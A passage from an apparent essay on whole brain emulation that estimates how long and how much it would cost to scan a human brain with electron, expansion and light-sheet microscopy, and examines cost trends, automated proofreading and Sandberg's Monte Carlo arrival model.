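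Their microscope used a spinning disc to scan about 300 points of light at once. It could resolve details about 280 nanometres apart sideways and 730 nanometres apart in depth, or about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. In 6.5 hours it imaged 0.00095 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, at an effective rate of 17 million voxels per second, including the time spent moving the sample and imaging overlaps between tiles.

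At this rate, one microscope would take 285 days to scan a cubic millimetre and about 940,000 years to scan a human brain. The informal estimate is lower, at 900,000 years, only because it rounds the sample up to 0.001 cubic millimetres. LICONN records voxels about as fast as Yin's electron microscopes, but each LICONN voxel covers nearly four times as much tissue.

The images were also good enough to trace. Two people followed 37 stretches of axon without seeing the separate label that marked the correct path, and between them they took one wrong turn in 0.88 millimetres. This is encouraging, but the sample was only about a thousandth the size of the largest electron microscope datasets. Tavakoli and colleagues also hadn't optimised the imaging for speed, so the result is a poor guide to the method's limits.

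### Faster light microscopes

A light-sheet microscope illuminates a whole plane of tissue at once and records it with a camera, so it doesn't have to scan the plane point by point. ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet instrument from the Allen Institute, has an unusually wide field of view and can image 50 cubic centimetres of swollen tissue per day.

The informal estimate of 16,000 microscope-years combines LICONN's tissue preparation with optics of this kind. It assumes that the faster microscope records voxels 56 times as quickly as LICONN's, or about 950 million per second. Collins and colleagues give ExA-SPIM's voxels as 1×1×2.5 micrometres at best. At that size, imaging 50 cubic centimetres a day would mean recording only about 230 million voxels per second, and the scan would take 68,000 microscope-years. The two rates might be compatible if those dimensions are actually the microscope's resolution,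 because its voxels would then be smaller and more numerous.

The bigger problem is that ExA-SPIM gets much of its speed from imaging a wide area at low resolution. LICONN's microscope resolves detail more than three times as fine in every direction. Even with 24-fold expansion, the most that Collins and colleagues consider, ExA-SPIM's voxels would correspond to 42×42×104 nanometres of original tissue. They put the largest voxels that would allow tracing at about 13×13×46 nanometres, or 18 nanometres on each side for cubes. Matching LICONN's resolution would take roughly 50-fold expansion. So using ExA-SPIM's camera and lenses with LICONN's gel wouldn't give both the speed and the detail.

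Another light-sheet experiment suggests that the combined speed is possible. A team led by Wang swelled the olfactory bulb of a mouse brain twofold and imaged the resulting 259 cubic millimetres in ten days, which implies about 700 million voxels per second. Their gel broke down under ultraviolet light, so they could image a layer, dissolve it and continue with the layer below. They could reconstruct axons but missed some dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) and synapses.

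Collins and colleagues calculate that the same microscope with 4.5-fold expansion could scan a human brain in 11,363 microscope-years, the fastest option in their comparison. I think this is too optimistic because they use voxel size as a stand-in for resolution, which they warn makes their numbers best cases. This matters a lot here because Wang's voxels were 56 nanometres wide, but ordinary light microscopes can't resolve details smaller than 200 nanometres. After 4.5-fold expansion, that limit corresponds to about 45 nanometres of original tissue, however small the voxels are.

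If Wang's microscope could instead image tissue expanded as much as LICONN's, with LICONN's voxel size and at its own current speed, scanning a human brain would take about 22,000 microscope-years. This supports the informal estimate better than ExA-SPIM does, but nobody has shown that the combination works. Greater expansion dilutes the dye, so the microscope may need longer exposures, although denser stains could compensate.

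Some light-sheet microscopes would take roughly as long as electron microscopes. Collins and colleagues also estimate that two sharper light-sheet designs, combined with 24-fold expansion, would need 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain, compared with the 490,000 projected for Zheng's electron microscopes.

| Method | Basis of the rate | Voxels per second per microscope | Microscope-years for a human brain |
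|---|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam electron microscope | Measured on the male fly | 0.7 million | 110 million |
| Automated transmission microscope (Yin) | Measured on 1 mm³ | 16 million | 3.6 million |
| 61-beam scanning microscope (Shapson-Coe) | Measured on 1 mm³ | 67 million | 1.05 million |
| Beam-steering transmission microscope (Zheng) | Projected, running 65% of the time | 134 million | 490,000 |
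| LICONN as published | Measured on 0.00095 mm³ | 17 million | 940,000 |
| LICONN tissue with Wang's light sheet | Hypothetical | 700 million | 22,000 |
| LICONN tissue with ExA-SPIM's speed | Hypothetical, and the optics are too coarse | 230–950 million | 16,000–68,000 |

### Could barcodes make coarser scans good enough?

E11 Bio's protein barcodes could change these totals by letting software trace neurons in less detailed images. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes the method, called PRISM. Each of 18 proteins is either present or absent in a neuron, which allows 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so many would share a barcode, but this is only a problem if software might confuse them. Payne expects later versions to have millions or billions of combinations.

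Payne wants to increase both the variety of barcodes and the imaged volume about tenfold each year, and predicted that a complete mouse connectome could follow within five years of December 2024. The method's first demonstration covered part of one brain region, the hippocampus.

Coarser voxels would save much of this time, because doubling a voxel's width in all three directions cuts the number of voxels eightfold. At 24-fold expansion, a human brain would fill about 16,600 litres, and ExA-SPIM could image it in about 900 microscope-years. The images would be too coarse for ordinary tracing, but perhaps not for tracing with barcodes. Collins and colleagues say that researchers haven't yet measured how much barcodes reduce the resolution needed.

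Reading the barcodes also takes extra passes, because researchers stain and image a few proteins at a time, then wash out the stain before starting on the next few. If each pass showed four proteins, 18 proteins would take five passes, and 900 microscope-years would become 4,500.

The same multiplication applies to any chemistry an emulation might need. Seven passes with LICONN as published would take about 6.6 million microscope-years. Tavakoli and colleagues found one way to save passes, which was to train software to predict the positions of two synaptic proteins from the general protein stain. They used the predictions to locate excitatory synapses, and the software scored 0.92 out of 1 for complete synapses in a test volume. They didn't attempt this for inhibitory synapses, which are less distinct in the images.

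### X-rays

X-ray microscopes can image thicker pieces of tissue without slicing them. The sample turns in the beam while a detector records images from many angles, and software uses them to calculate the three-dimensional interior. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the thicker pieces to simplify reconstruction, but still call the technique emerging.

Faster scans capture less detail. In a 2007 experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, researchers used X-rays to image a larval fly's brain in half an hour. The resolution was about one micrometre, fine enough to identify individual neurons but probably not synapses. Finer images need more X-rays, which damage the tissue.

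The brightest X-ray sources are also harder to add than light microscopes. They are synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators that can be hundreds of metres around and that many research groups share. Collins and colleagues recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone invests heavily in a human connectome, but they don't give an imaging rate for these methods. Without a sustained rate measured on a large sample at synaptic resolution, any estimate of the microscope-years needed would be a guess.

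### The four-year scenario from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom sketched a much quicker scan in their roadmap, with 1,000 machines cutting a brain into 50-nanometre slices and collecting them on tape. Each machine would work ten times as fast as the prototype of the time, which could have cut about 10 cubic millimetres in three months. Together, the machines would take 3.5 years to cut a 1.4-litre brain.

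For the imaging they proposed 1,000 scanning electron microscopes with 1,000 beams each. If every beam recorded a million voxels per second, the microscopes would record 10¹² per second between them. The whole brain would contain 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, but they assumed that only a tenth of it might need full resolution:

1.1 × 10²⁰ voxels ÷ 10¹² voxels per second = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years

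The whole job would therefore take about four years if the microscopes imaged early slices while the machines cut later ones, or about seven years if imaging had to wait until all the cutting was finished.

Of these assumptions, the one about the speed of each beam has held up. Shapson-Coe's microscope averaged 67 million voxels per second with 61 beams, or 1.1 million per beam, and sustained this for most of a year.

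Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a 1,000-beam microscope was reachable within ten years, but in 2025 Collins and colleagues listed a 91-beam model as the faster version on the market. At Shapson-Coe's speed per beam, a thousand of these 91-beam microscopes would take about 35 years to image the same tenth of the brain and about 350 years to image all of it.

Cutting has come closer to the speed the scenario needs, which is about 1.1 cubic millimetres a day per machine. A system called GridTape can collect over 4,000 slices a day, each about one square millimetre in area, for a total of 0.16 cubic millimetres. That is only slightly faster than the 2008 prototype. But another group reliably cut 3×3 millimetre slices, and Collins and colleagues estimate that combining the two would give 1.44 cubic millimetres a day. This would beat the 2008 target, but it assumes that a machine can cut the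 larger slices just as quickly.

Nobody has assembled close to the required number of microscopes. Yin's team had six, the fly team seven and Zheng's team four. The shortage is partly due to limited money, so it is weaker evidence about feasibility than the missing beams are.

Imaging only a tenth of the tissue finely remains an assumption, since both cubic-millimetre datasets used 4-nanometre pixels. The 2008 calculation also leaves out the time for a coarse first scan to show operators where to image finely. Scanning the whole brain first with 20-nanometre pixels, rather than the 5-nanometre pixels used for fine imaging, would add 6.9 × 10¹⁹ voxels and extend the imaging from 3.5 years to 5.7. Using 50-nanometre pixels for the first scan would add only about four months, but might not show which areas need finer imaging.

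### Staining and swelling a whole brain

However fast the microscope is, the stain must first reach the middle of the tissue. Collins and colleagues report that improved methods can stain whole mouse brains consistently, but a human brain is about 13 times as wide, judging by the cube root of the ratio of their volumes. The time a chemical takes to diffuse through tissue grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a soak that takes one week for a mouse brain would take about three and a half years for a human one. By then the outer layers might be overstained or damaged.

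Operators would presumably cut the brain into pieces before staining it, and they might be able to deliver some of the chemicals through its blood vessels. Cutting it first shortens each soak, but thousands or millions of pieces then have to be stained consistently.

Expansion makes consistency harder. At LICONN's scale, a human brain would become about 4,400 litres of gel. Tavakoli and colleagues found that good expansion depended on the quality of one ingredient, sodium acrylate, which varied from batch to batch. Their expansion factor averaged 15.4, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If two neighbouring blocks differed by that much, their adjoining faces would differ in width by about 11%, and software would have to match the thin fibres crossing from one to the other. The gels can also distort over long distances or tear during handling.

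### Lost slices and damaged edges

The MICrONS project cut a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into about 25,000 slices, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. Slicing a human brain the same way would produce 30 billion slices. Using 3×3 millimetre slices would still produce more than 3 billion. The informal estimate gives only 30 to 40 million, but each slice would have to be about 34 millimetres square and 30 nanometres thick, far larger than the slices Collins and colleagues describe.

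Some slices will fold, tear or disappear. Suppose one in a thousand is lost, independently of the others. An axon running straight through ten centimetres of brain would cross 2.5 million slices, each 40 nanometres thick. About 2,500 of those slices would be missing, including two in a row in two or three places. Software can often bridge a gap of one slice. Wider gaps are riskier because a thin axon can change direction or pass close to a similar one before it reappears. Real losses would probably come in clusters, for example when a blade wears out or a length of tape is damaged, so long gaps would be more common than in this calculation.

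Thicker slabs reduce the number of cuts, but each cut still destroys some tissue. The fly team had to join 66 slabs. Michał Januszewski of Google Research explained in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that small gaps remained between the slabs, and his team used a generative AI model to make the tissue look continuous. This helps the tracing software, but the model can't recover what was in the gaps. An error in matching a thin axon across a gap would connect one neuron's output to another neuron's targets.

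Expanded tissue may be easier to cut safely because the same cut removes a smaller share of the original material. When Collins and colleagues wrote their comparison, they knew of no proper method for cutting brain tissue either before or after expansion. Tavakoli and colleagues have since demonstrated one on a small scale. They imaged the top layer of a gel, sliced off most of what they had imaged, and then imaged the next layer with some overlap. Each cut ran through tissue they had already imaged, so nothing was lost between layers. In 12 rounds, they covered a depth of 205 micrometres.

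That solves only part of the problem, because the tissue was already in thin sections before they expanded it. They usually worked with sections 50 micrometres thick and also tested sections of 300 micrometres. A human brain would have to be cut into many such pieces while its fibres were still at their original size, and the demonstration didn't join pieces that had been expanded separately.

### Storing the images

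The MICrONS sample produced 1.6 petabytes of data. At the same density, a human brain would produce 1.2 million times as much, or about 1.9 zettabytes (1.9 million petabytes). Collins and colleagues estimate only 206 exabytes (0.206 zettabytes), about a ninth of that, because they assume cubic voxels 18 nanometres wide and one byte per voxel. Additional stains would multiply either figure.

To finish in one year, the microscopes would have to produce between 6.5 and 60 terabytes per second. The data might not all have to be stored at once, because computers could process each part of the brain as it arrived and then delete the images. The images could also be compressed. Collins and colleagues cite software that compressed electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the tracing significantly worse, which would reduce 1.9 zettabytes to about 15 exabytes.

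Deleting the original images is risky when the brain can't be scanned again. If researchers later found that their software had misread a type of synapse, they would need those images to correct the error. Slices on tape offer some protection because operators can rescan them if they stay in good condition, while ion beams and dissolving gels leave no tissue to rescan.

### What more machines can't speed up

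Adding microscopes shortens the imaging but not the preparation:

total time = preparation time + (microscope-years ÷ number of microscopes)

With LICONN as published, a million microscopes would finish the imaging in about 11 months, and ten million in about five weeks. At that speed, the time taken by the chemistry starts to matter. Expansion protocols often take up to a week for each piece, mostly spent waiting for chemicals to soak in, gels to set and tissue to swell. Laboratories can process many pieces in parallel, but this doesn't shorten the time each piece takes, and every extra round of staining lengthens it.

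The size of the pieces also limits how quickly a scan could finish, because two microscopes can't easily image the same piece at once. A piece one millimetre square and 300 micrometres thick would occupy a LICONN microscope for about 86 days. Finishing sooner would require either a faster microscope or smaller pieces, and smaller pieces would create more edges where fibres could be lost.

The longest delay may come before the first human brain scan. Destructive scanning allows only one attempt per person, so a careful team would first scan a whole mouse brain, and perhaps a larger animal's, and check that the result contained what an emulation needs. The team would have to learn from each test before starting the next, so even an unlimited supply of microscopes would not let them run the tests all at once.

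## How fast is brain scanning improving?

The largest finished connectome has grown from about 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,691 in the male fly, doubling about every four years. Over the same period, the cost of mapping a neuron in a small animal has fallen more than a hundredfold. But nobody has finished even a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain, mainly because people still have to correct the software's tracing of neurons. New software may soon remove most of that work. If costs keep falling at their historical rate, a human connectome will stay unaffordable until about 2060 or later. Under the fastest current projection, it would become affordable in the early 2030s.

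### The maps so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They imaged slices with an electron microscope and traced every neuron by hand, because the computers of the time couldn't do it. Their map combined data from eight worms and filled 340 pages.

The first map of an adult fly's whole brain came nearly four decades later. Researchers published a map of half an adult fly's brain in 2020, a larva's brain in 2023, and an adult female's complete brain in 2024. Asterisk's *We Can Must and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* credits the 2024 map to a consortium across 127 institutions and calls it only the second complete connectome, a count that omits the larva. The images of the adult brain had existed since 2018, so tracing and checking them took about six years.

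In 1979 Francis Crick gave the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something it was "no use asking for". By 2025 a team of more than 100 scientists had mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain (New York Times, 2025).

| Published | Tissue | Size | Imaging | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 neurons | Electron microscope, slices | All traced by hand |
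| 2024 | Female fly, whole brain | 139,255 neurons | Electron microscope, slices | Finished |
| 2024 | Human cortex | 1.05 mm³, about 16,000 neurons | 61-beam electron microscope, slices | 104 neurons |
| 2025 | Mouse visual cortex | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons | Several electron microscopes, slices | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| 2025 | Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 neurons in a 0.082 mm³ block | Seven ion-beam electron microscopes | Finished, 44 person-years |

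No larger volume of densely traced brain tissue appears to have followed the mouse sample.

The two cubic-millimetre samples are much larger than a fly's brain but mostly unchecked. A mouse neuron has far more branches than a fly neuron, and Lab Manager reports four kilometres of axons in the mouse sample. The 44 person-years spent on the male fly come to about half an hour per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. A mouse pyramidal cell takes about 40 hours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, even counting only its local branches. Pyramidal cells are large cortical neurons and among the hardest to trace. If every neuron in the mouse sample took that long, checking them all would take 2,400 person-years.

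Experts checking the human sample spent only about 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, checking all 16,000 neurons would take 28 person-years. The time per neuron may have been short partly because the sample was a slab 170 micrometres thick, so it contained just a fragment of most neurons.

### What it costs to map a neuron

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the research by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the cost per neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects a fall to about $1 by 2030. It also charts the budgets at which whole connectomes might become affordable, $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. That is about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.16 per human neuron. If the projection held for human tissue, a human connectome would come within budget around 2030.

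The evidence for this trend is limited. The historical data cover only three projects, on the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish, and Zanichelli and colleagues had to estimate the cost of each. They added experts' guesses about current costs. The worm figure, $16,500 per neuron before rounding, implies that the whole project cost about $5 million in today's money.

The zebrafish figure, one of the three points on the trend, is roughly $100 per neuron. Schons reports that the main zebrafish project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, which agrees with this figure because a larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons. But that money also paid for recordings of the living fish's brain, and the team had not finished proofreading the connectome when Schons wrote.

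All three are also small animals. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the current cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron. Much of the difference in cost comes from the amount of tissue per neuron. Brain volume divided by the number of neurons is about 330 cubic micrometres for the male fly, 7,100 for a mouse and 14,000 for a human. Scanning a mouse brain therefore means imaging and tracing more than twenty times as much tissue for each neuron as scanning a fly brain.

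The cost of imaging a neuron also varies a lot within a brain. About 69 billion of a human's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so each should cost much less to image than a neuron in the cortex.

The meaning of "cost" also varies. The historical series covers preparing and slicing the tissue, imaging it, tracing the neurons and proofreading, but not the molecular labels or recordings of activity that an emulation might need. For mice, Schons gives about $1,000 as the cost of proofreading alone and, in the guide, as the minimum for the whole process. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that proofreading a pyramidal cell costs $400, based on 40 hours of outsourced work at $10 an hour, but say a customer might pay $500 to $1,000.

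Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars and later ones tens of millions, because the first project would have bought the microscopes and other equipment. Cost per neuron could therefore fall tenfold without any improvement in the technology.

### The Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse connectome with electron microscopes. Schons reports the estimate as $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The project could take up to 17 years.

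Payne reproduces a breakdown with a third item, $400 million a year for two years for software to align the images and trace the neurons. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but with all three items included, that is true only at the top of the range, and the share is about 87% at the bottom. His breakdown is not entirely consistent either, because it lists proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would come to $14–30 billion.

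Even so, the proofreading total is plausible. It comes to $100–300 per neuron, which is less than the $400 cost for a pyramidal cell, as expected if most neurons are easier to check.

The imaging figure depends more on how costs are counted. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced electron microscope at $0.5–10 million, and maintenance over three to five years at about the same amount. Twenty microscopes would therefore cost $20–400 million, which fits Wellcome's estimate. But they also give running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those rates, imaging would cost $0.9–4.4 billion if twenty microscopes ran continuously for five years, a total of 876,000 microscope-hours.

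Storage could also be expensive. Payne, citing Wellcome, says keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

### How automated proofreading changes the estimate

Tracing software can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons into one. People find these errors by looking through the images and the reconstructed shapes, which is slow because a thin axon may cross thousands of images.

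Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, automates much of this judgement. It first divides the images into fragments and finds many possible ways to join them. A neural network then scores the shape of each combination. Its developers trained the network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it can reject combinations whose branches or curves don't look like those of a real neuron. In tests on axons from mouse cortex, the system made about a tenth as many errors as earlier software. The developers estimated that people could proofread a mouse brain up to 84 times as fast with it.

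Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would still need 7.4 million hours of human work, which would cost $74 million at $10 an hour. Without the 84-fold gain, the cost would be $6.2 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range. This suggests that the two estimates use similar assumptions, so it's reasonable to apply the gain to Wellcome's figures.

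| Step | Wellcome, 2023 | Proofreading 84 times cheaper | Software tracing also 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Alignment and software tracing | $800 million | $800 million | $80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.35 billion | $0.36–0.63 billion |

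Making proofreading 84 times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of only 7 to 16, because the other costs stay the same. Imaging would then cost more than proofreading, and computing would cost the most. Payne claims that efficient software can trace neurons for a tenth to a hundredth of Wellcome's figure. If even the tenfold saving is real, imaging would make up about half of the total cost, up from 1–3%. Further reductions in the cost of connectomes would then depend mainly on better microscopes.

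These figures assume that the gain of "up to" 84 times applies everywhere in the brain. The developers measured it on one set of high-quality images, and a whole brain would include damaged tissue and missing slices, which are among the main causes of tracing errors. The table also leaves out storage and any extra computing PATHFINDER requires. Zanichelli and colleagues say the method would transform the economics of connectomics only if it works on other datasets and types of image.

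The other recent gains are smaller. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained software on people's corrections to the male fly map. For one type of proofreading task, they found the software could deliver 90% of the benefit for 20% of the cost. The last 10% of the benefit would therefore take the other 80% of the cost, making it about 36 times as expensive per unit as the rest. This expense matters for emulation if a copy of a particular person needs nearly all the connections.

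The software also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the share of connections running between two traced neurons by only 1.3 percentage points.

*Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tracing system that needs no training on new data and cuts manual proofreading time by about a third. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps in *ConnectomeBench2*, which other groups can use to train and compare their software. The paper still describes proofreading as the slowest step in making a connectome.

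These results are hard to turn into a rate of progress. In 2019, a group spent about 4,000 hours correcting a 90×90×60 micrometre block of mouse cortex, or about 120 cubic micrometres an hour. PATHFINDER's figure is 550 times higher. But the two projects used different images and different standards for a finished neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that differences like these make a precise historical trend impossible.

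### Extending the trend to a human brain

A simple extrapolation still shows how much the assumed rate of progress matters. If costs fall by half at regular intervals, then:

years needed = log₂(cost now ÷ cost required) × years per halving

For small animals, the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 in 2025, halving every 5.3 years on average. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that it will fall to $1 by 2030. To do so, it would have to halve every nine months, about seven times as fast as before.

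| Goal | Cost per neuron in 2025 | Halving every 5.3 years | Halving every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse for $1 billion | $1,000 | 2057 | 2030 |
| Human for $100 billion | $100 | 2059 | 2030 |
| Human for $100 billion | $1,000 | 2077 | 2032 |
| Human for $10 billion | $1,000 | 2094 | 2035 |

The third row is the most relevant to a human brain, because human neurons are more like mouse neurons than fly or fish neurons. Switching between the slow and fast rates moves its date by 45 years. Reducing the budget to $10 billion, one of Schons's thresholds, delays the date by 17 years at the slow rate but only about three at the fast rate.

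Neither rate is very believable. The slow one looks too pessimistic for mice, because PATHFINDER and cheaper tracing would already bring the cost down to $5–9 per neuron if they work as claimed. An 84-fold improvement equals 34 years of progress at the slow rate.

The fast rate has a different problem, which is that software can't reduce the cost of imaging. Wellcome estimates that cost at $3–4 per mouse neuron. A human neuron has about twice as much tissue around it, so imaging alone would cost $6–8 per neuron, or $480–720 billion for the whole brain. The total price per neuron can't fall to $1 until imaging becomes several times cheaper. Human proofreading would also remain expensive. At PATHFINDER's speed, a human brain would take 18 billion hours to proofread, which would cost about $180 billion at $10 an hour.

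More realistically, the cost might first drop suddenly because of better software, then keep falling at the slow rate. Suppose the lowest mouse estimate in the Wellcome table, $0.36–0.63 billion, were already achievable in 2025. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so the human cost would be $0.9–1.5 trillion. That cost would have to halve three or four times to reach $100 billion, which would happen between 2042 and 2046 at the slow rate.

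Schons's estimate reaches $100 billion sooner because he starts from a lower cost for a mouse connectome and multiplies it by 1,000. He expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, but says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that helped map the mouse sample, also described human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

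Expansion microscopy might bring these dates forward. Payne says it can match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, which would reduce the cost of imaging a human brain to about $50–70 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests only about $4 billion for an optimised set-up, roughly the price of 16,000 light-sheet microscopes at $250,000 each. This estimate assumes a speed and resolution that nobody has yet combined.

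All these dates refer to when a connectome becomes affordable. A team would then still have to buy the machines and do the scan.

### Kurzweil's doublings

The resolution of the destructive scanning methods that can show synapses has barely improved since 2008. Electron microscopes already had a resolution better than ten nanometres in the 1930s and passed two nanometres in 1944. The sharpest images in the cubic-millimetre datasets have pixels of 4 nanometres, compared with the 5 nanometres available in 2008. The American futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in the 2000s that the resolution of brain scanning was improving by regular doublings, much as computer chips were. If resolution had doubled every two years since 2008, the pixels would now be smaller than an atom.

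Light microscopy has come closer to his pattern. Swelling the tissue let light microscopes resolve details of about 70 nanometres in 2015 and, with LICONN, 20 nanometres a decade later. That is fewer than two doublings of resolution in ten years. Scans of living human brains remain far coarser because of the physical limits on MRI and light.

The quantity of data has grown more regularly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that the capacity to collect brain data has increased about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling every 4.3 years. The largest finished connectome has grown at almost the same rate. Recordings from living neurons have grown at a similar pace, from about a thousand data points per second in the 1980s to a million or more today.

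The match is weak evidence for the trend, because for connectomes it depends almost entirely on the worm and fly maps. A forecaster in 2019 would have had only the worm map, and would have seen no growth in the largest finished map for 33 years. But the broad pattern suggests that Kurzweil tracked the wrong quantity. Faster imaging and cheaper proofreading would make a human scan much more practical, but sharper images wouldn't.

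### Who pays for the microscopes?

Computer chips improved quickly partly because billions of people bought them, which gave manufacturers money and a reason to develop the next generation. Connectomics has no such mass market. Only a handful of facilities have several of the fastest electron microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A manufacturer that made its microscope ten times faster might sell only a few dozen of them.

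The slow development of multi-beam microscopes fits this explanation. The German company Zeiss had built one with 61 beams by 2015 and one with 91 by 2019, but the number was still 91 in 2025. Expansion microscopy has an advantage because it can use light microscopes that many other biologists also buy. Tracing software benefits in the same way from the much larger market for AI chips and methods.

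Grants therefore determine how fast most of the specialised equipment improves. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years. At that rate, a $1 billion mouse connectome would take more than a year of the whole field's funding, and a $100 billion human connectome would take 125 years. A government or a very rich company could still decide to pay, which would change the arrival date more than any steady trend and would be hard to predict from past costs.

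The largest public programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says only that the work will take many years.

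One of its projects, led by Harvard with Google and others, received $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus. Changes in NIH's priorities seem to have disrupted the funding in early 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work was continuing without it. Google can afford to continue its part, but a university laboratory may have to stop if it loses a grant.

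The Allen Institute leads another project, which received about $6.1 million in its first year to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of connected regions deep in the mouse brain and in the cortex. It plans to use two 91-beam microscopes over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these machines, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. That is roughly three times the 80 microscope-years they project for machines running continuously. Scaling up the project's own plan to a whole mouse brain gives 100 machines. Real projects may therefore run well below a microscope's best speed.

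E11 Bio, the non-profit behind the protein barcodes, has already fallen behind its schedule for a mouse connectome. Payne promised in a 2024 roadmap that a detailed first paper would come out in early 2025, but it came out that October. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) released the tools to other laboratories at the same time, in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*. The paper's sample was about 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. Even at the planned tenfold growth each year, the team would reach a whole mouse brain in mid-2030, some months after its five-year target.

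## Will scanning be the last technology to arrive?

The best evidence suggests that neuroscience will delay the first human emulation longer than scanning will, unless nobody pays for the scan. In Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), scanning came last in only 8% of simulated futures. But he assumed a scanning project would take about ten years, and he set no limit on what it could spend. If his projects had to pay for scans out of the same budgets he gave them for computers, and scanning costs kept falling at their historical rate, scanning could come last in most of those futures.

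### How Sandberg's model works

Sandberg ran his Monte Carlo model 100,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time and counting how often each outcome occurred. Each run produced dates for computing hardware, scanning and neuroscience, by which he meant knowing how to turn a scan into a working model. In the model, emulation arrived on the latest of the three dates.

The hardware date took the most steps to calculate. The model first drew the level of detail an emulation would need, usually close to level 5 on the 2008 scale, and calculated the computing power this required. It then drew a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Last, it drew a future path for computer prices. Sandberg made these paths by resampling historical data on computing power per dollar and fitting an S-shaped curve to each sample, so that progress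 eventually levelled off. The hardware date was the year when the budget could buy enough computing power to run one emulation at natural speed.

Across the possible futures for the price of computing, the amount of computing a dollar would buy in 2100 varied by a factor of about 10³⁷, even with the most extreme tenth of those futures excluded.

In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience both started on the same date, some time in the 30 years after 2014, when researchers would move from small exploratory samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Scanning then took a number of years drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, with any negative number made positive. Sandberg chose ten years because he thought of scanning as engineering, comparable to sequencing the human genome. He gave neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years because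 he doubted that anyone could estimate progress on such an open-ended problem.

arrival = latest of (hardware date, start + scanning years, start + neuroscience years)

Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the successful scenarios, before 2053 in a quarter and after 2080 in another quarter. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These figures leave out the fifth of all scenarios in which computers levelled off before they were good enough for emulation.

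Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data, in which computers became good enough sooner but levelled off at a lower level. The median date moved to 2059, and scanning came last in 17% of successful scenarios, neuroscience in 51% and hardware in 32%. Scanning's share doubled even though his assumptions about scanning had not changed. He also tried replacing the S-curve with steady exponential growth, which fitted the long history of computing but missed its recent speed-up. The median date then moved to 2115, and hardware usually came last.

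### Where the 8% comes from

The 8% depends on the assumed ten-year scanning project, because the model contains no data on microscopes. If the project's length has a mean and standard deviation of ten years, the median project takes about 10.5 years and only one in 44 takes more than 30. If every starting year from 2014 to 2044 is also equally likely, scanning is ready in 2041 on average and after 2064 in fewer than 3% of runs, so it could rarely be the last technology to arrive.

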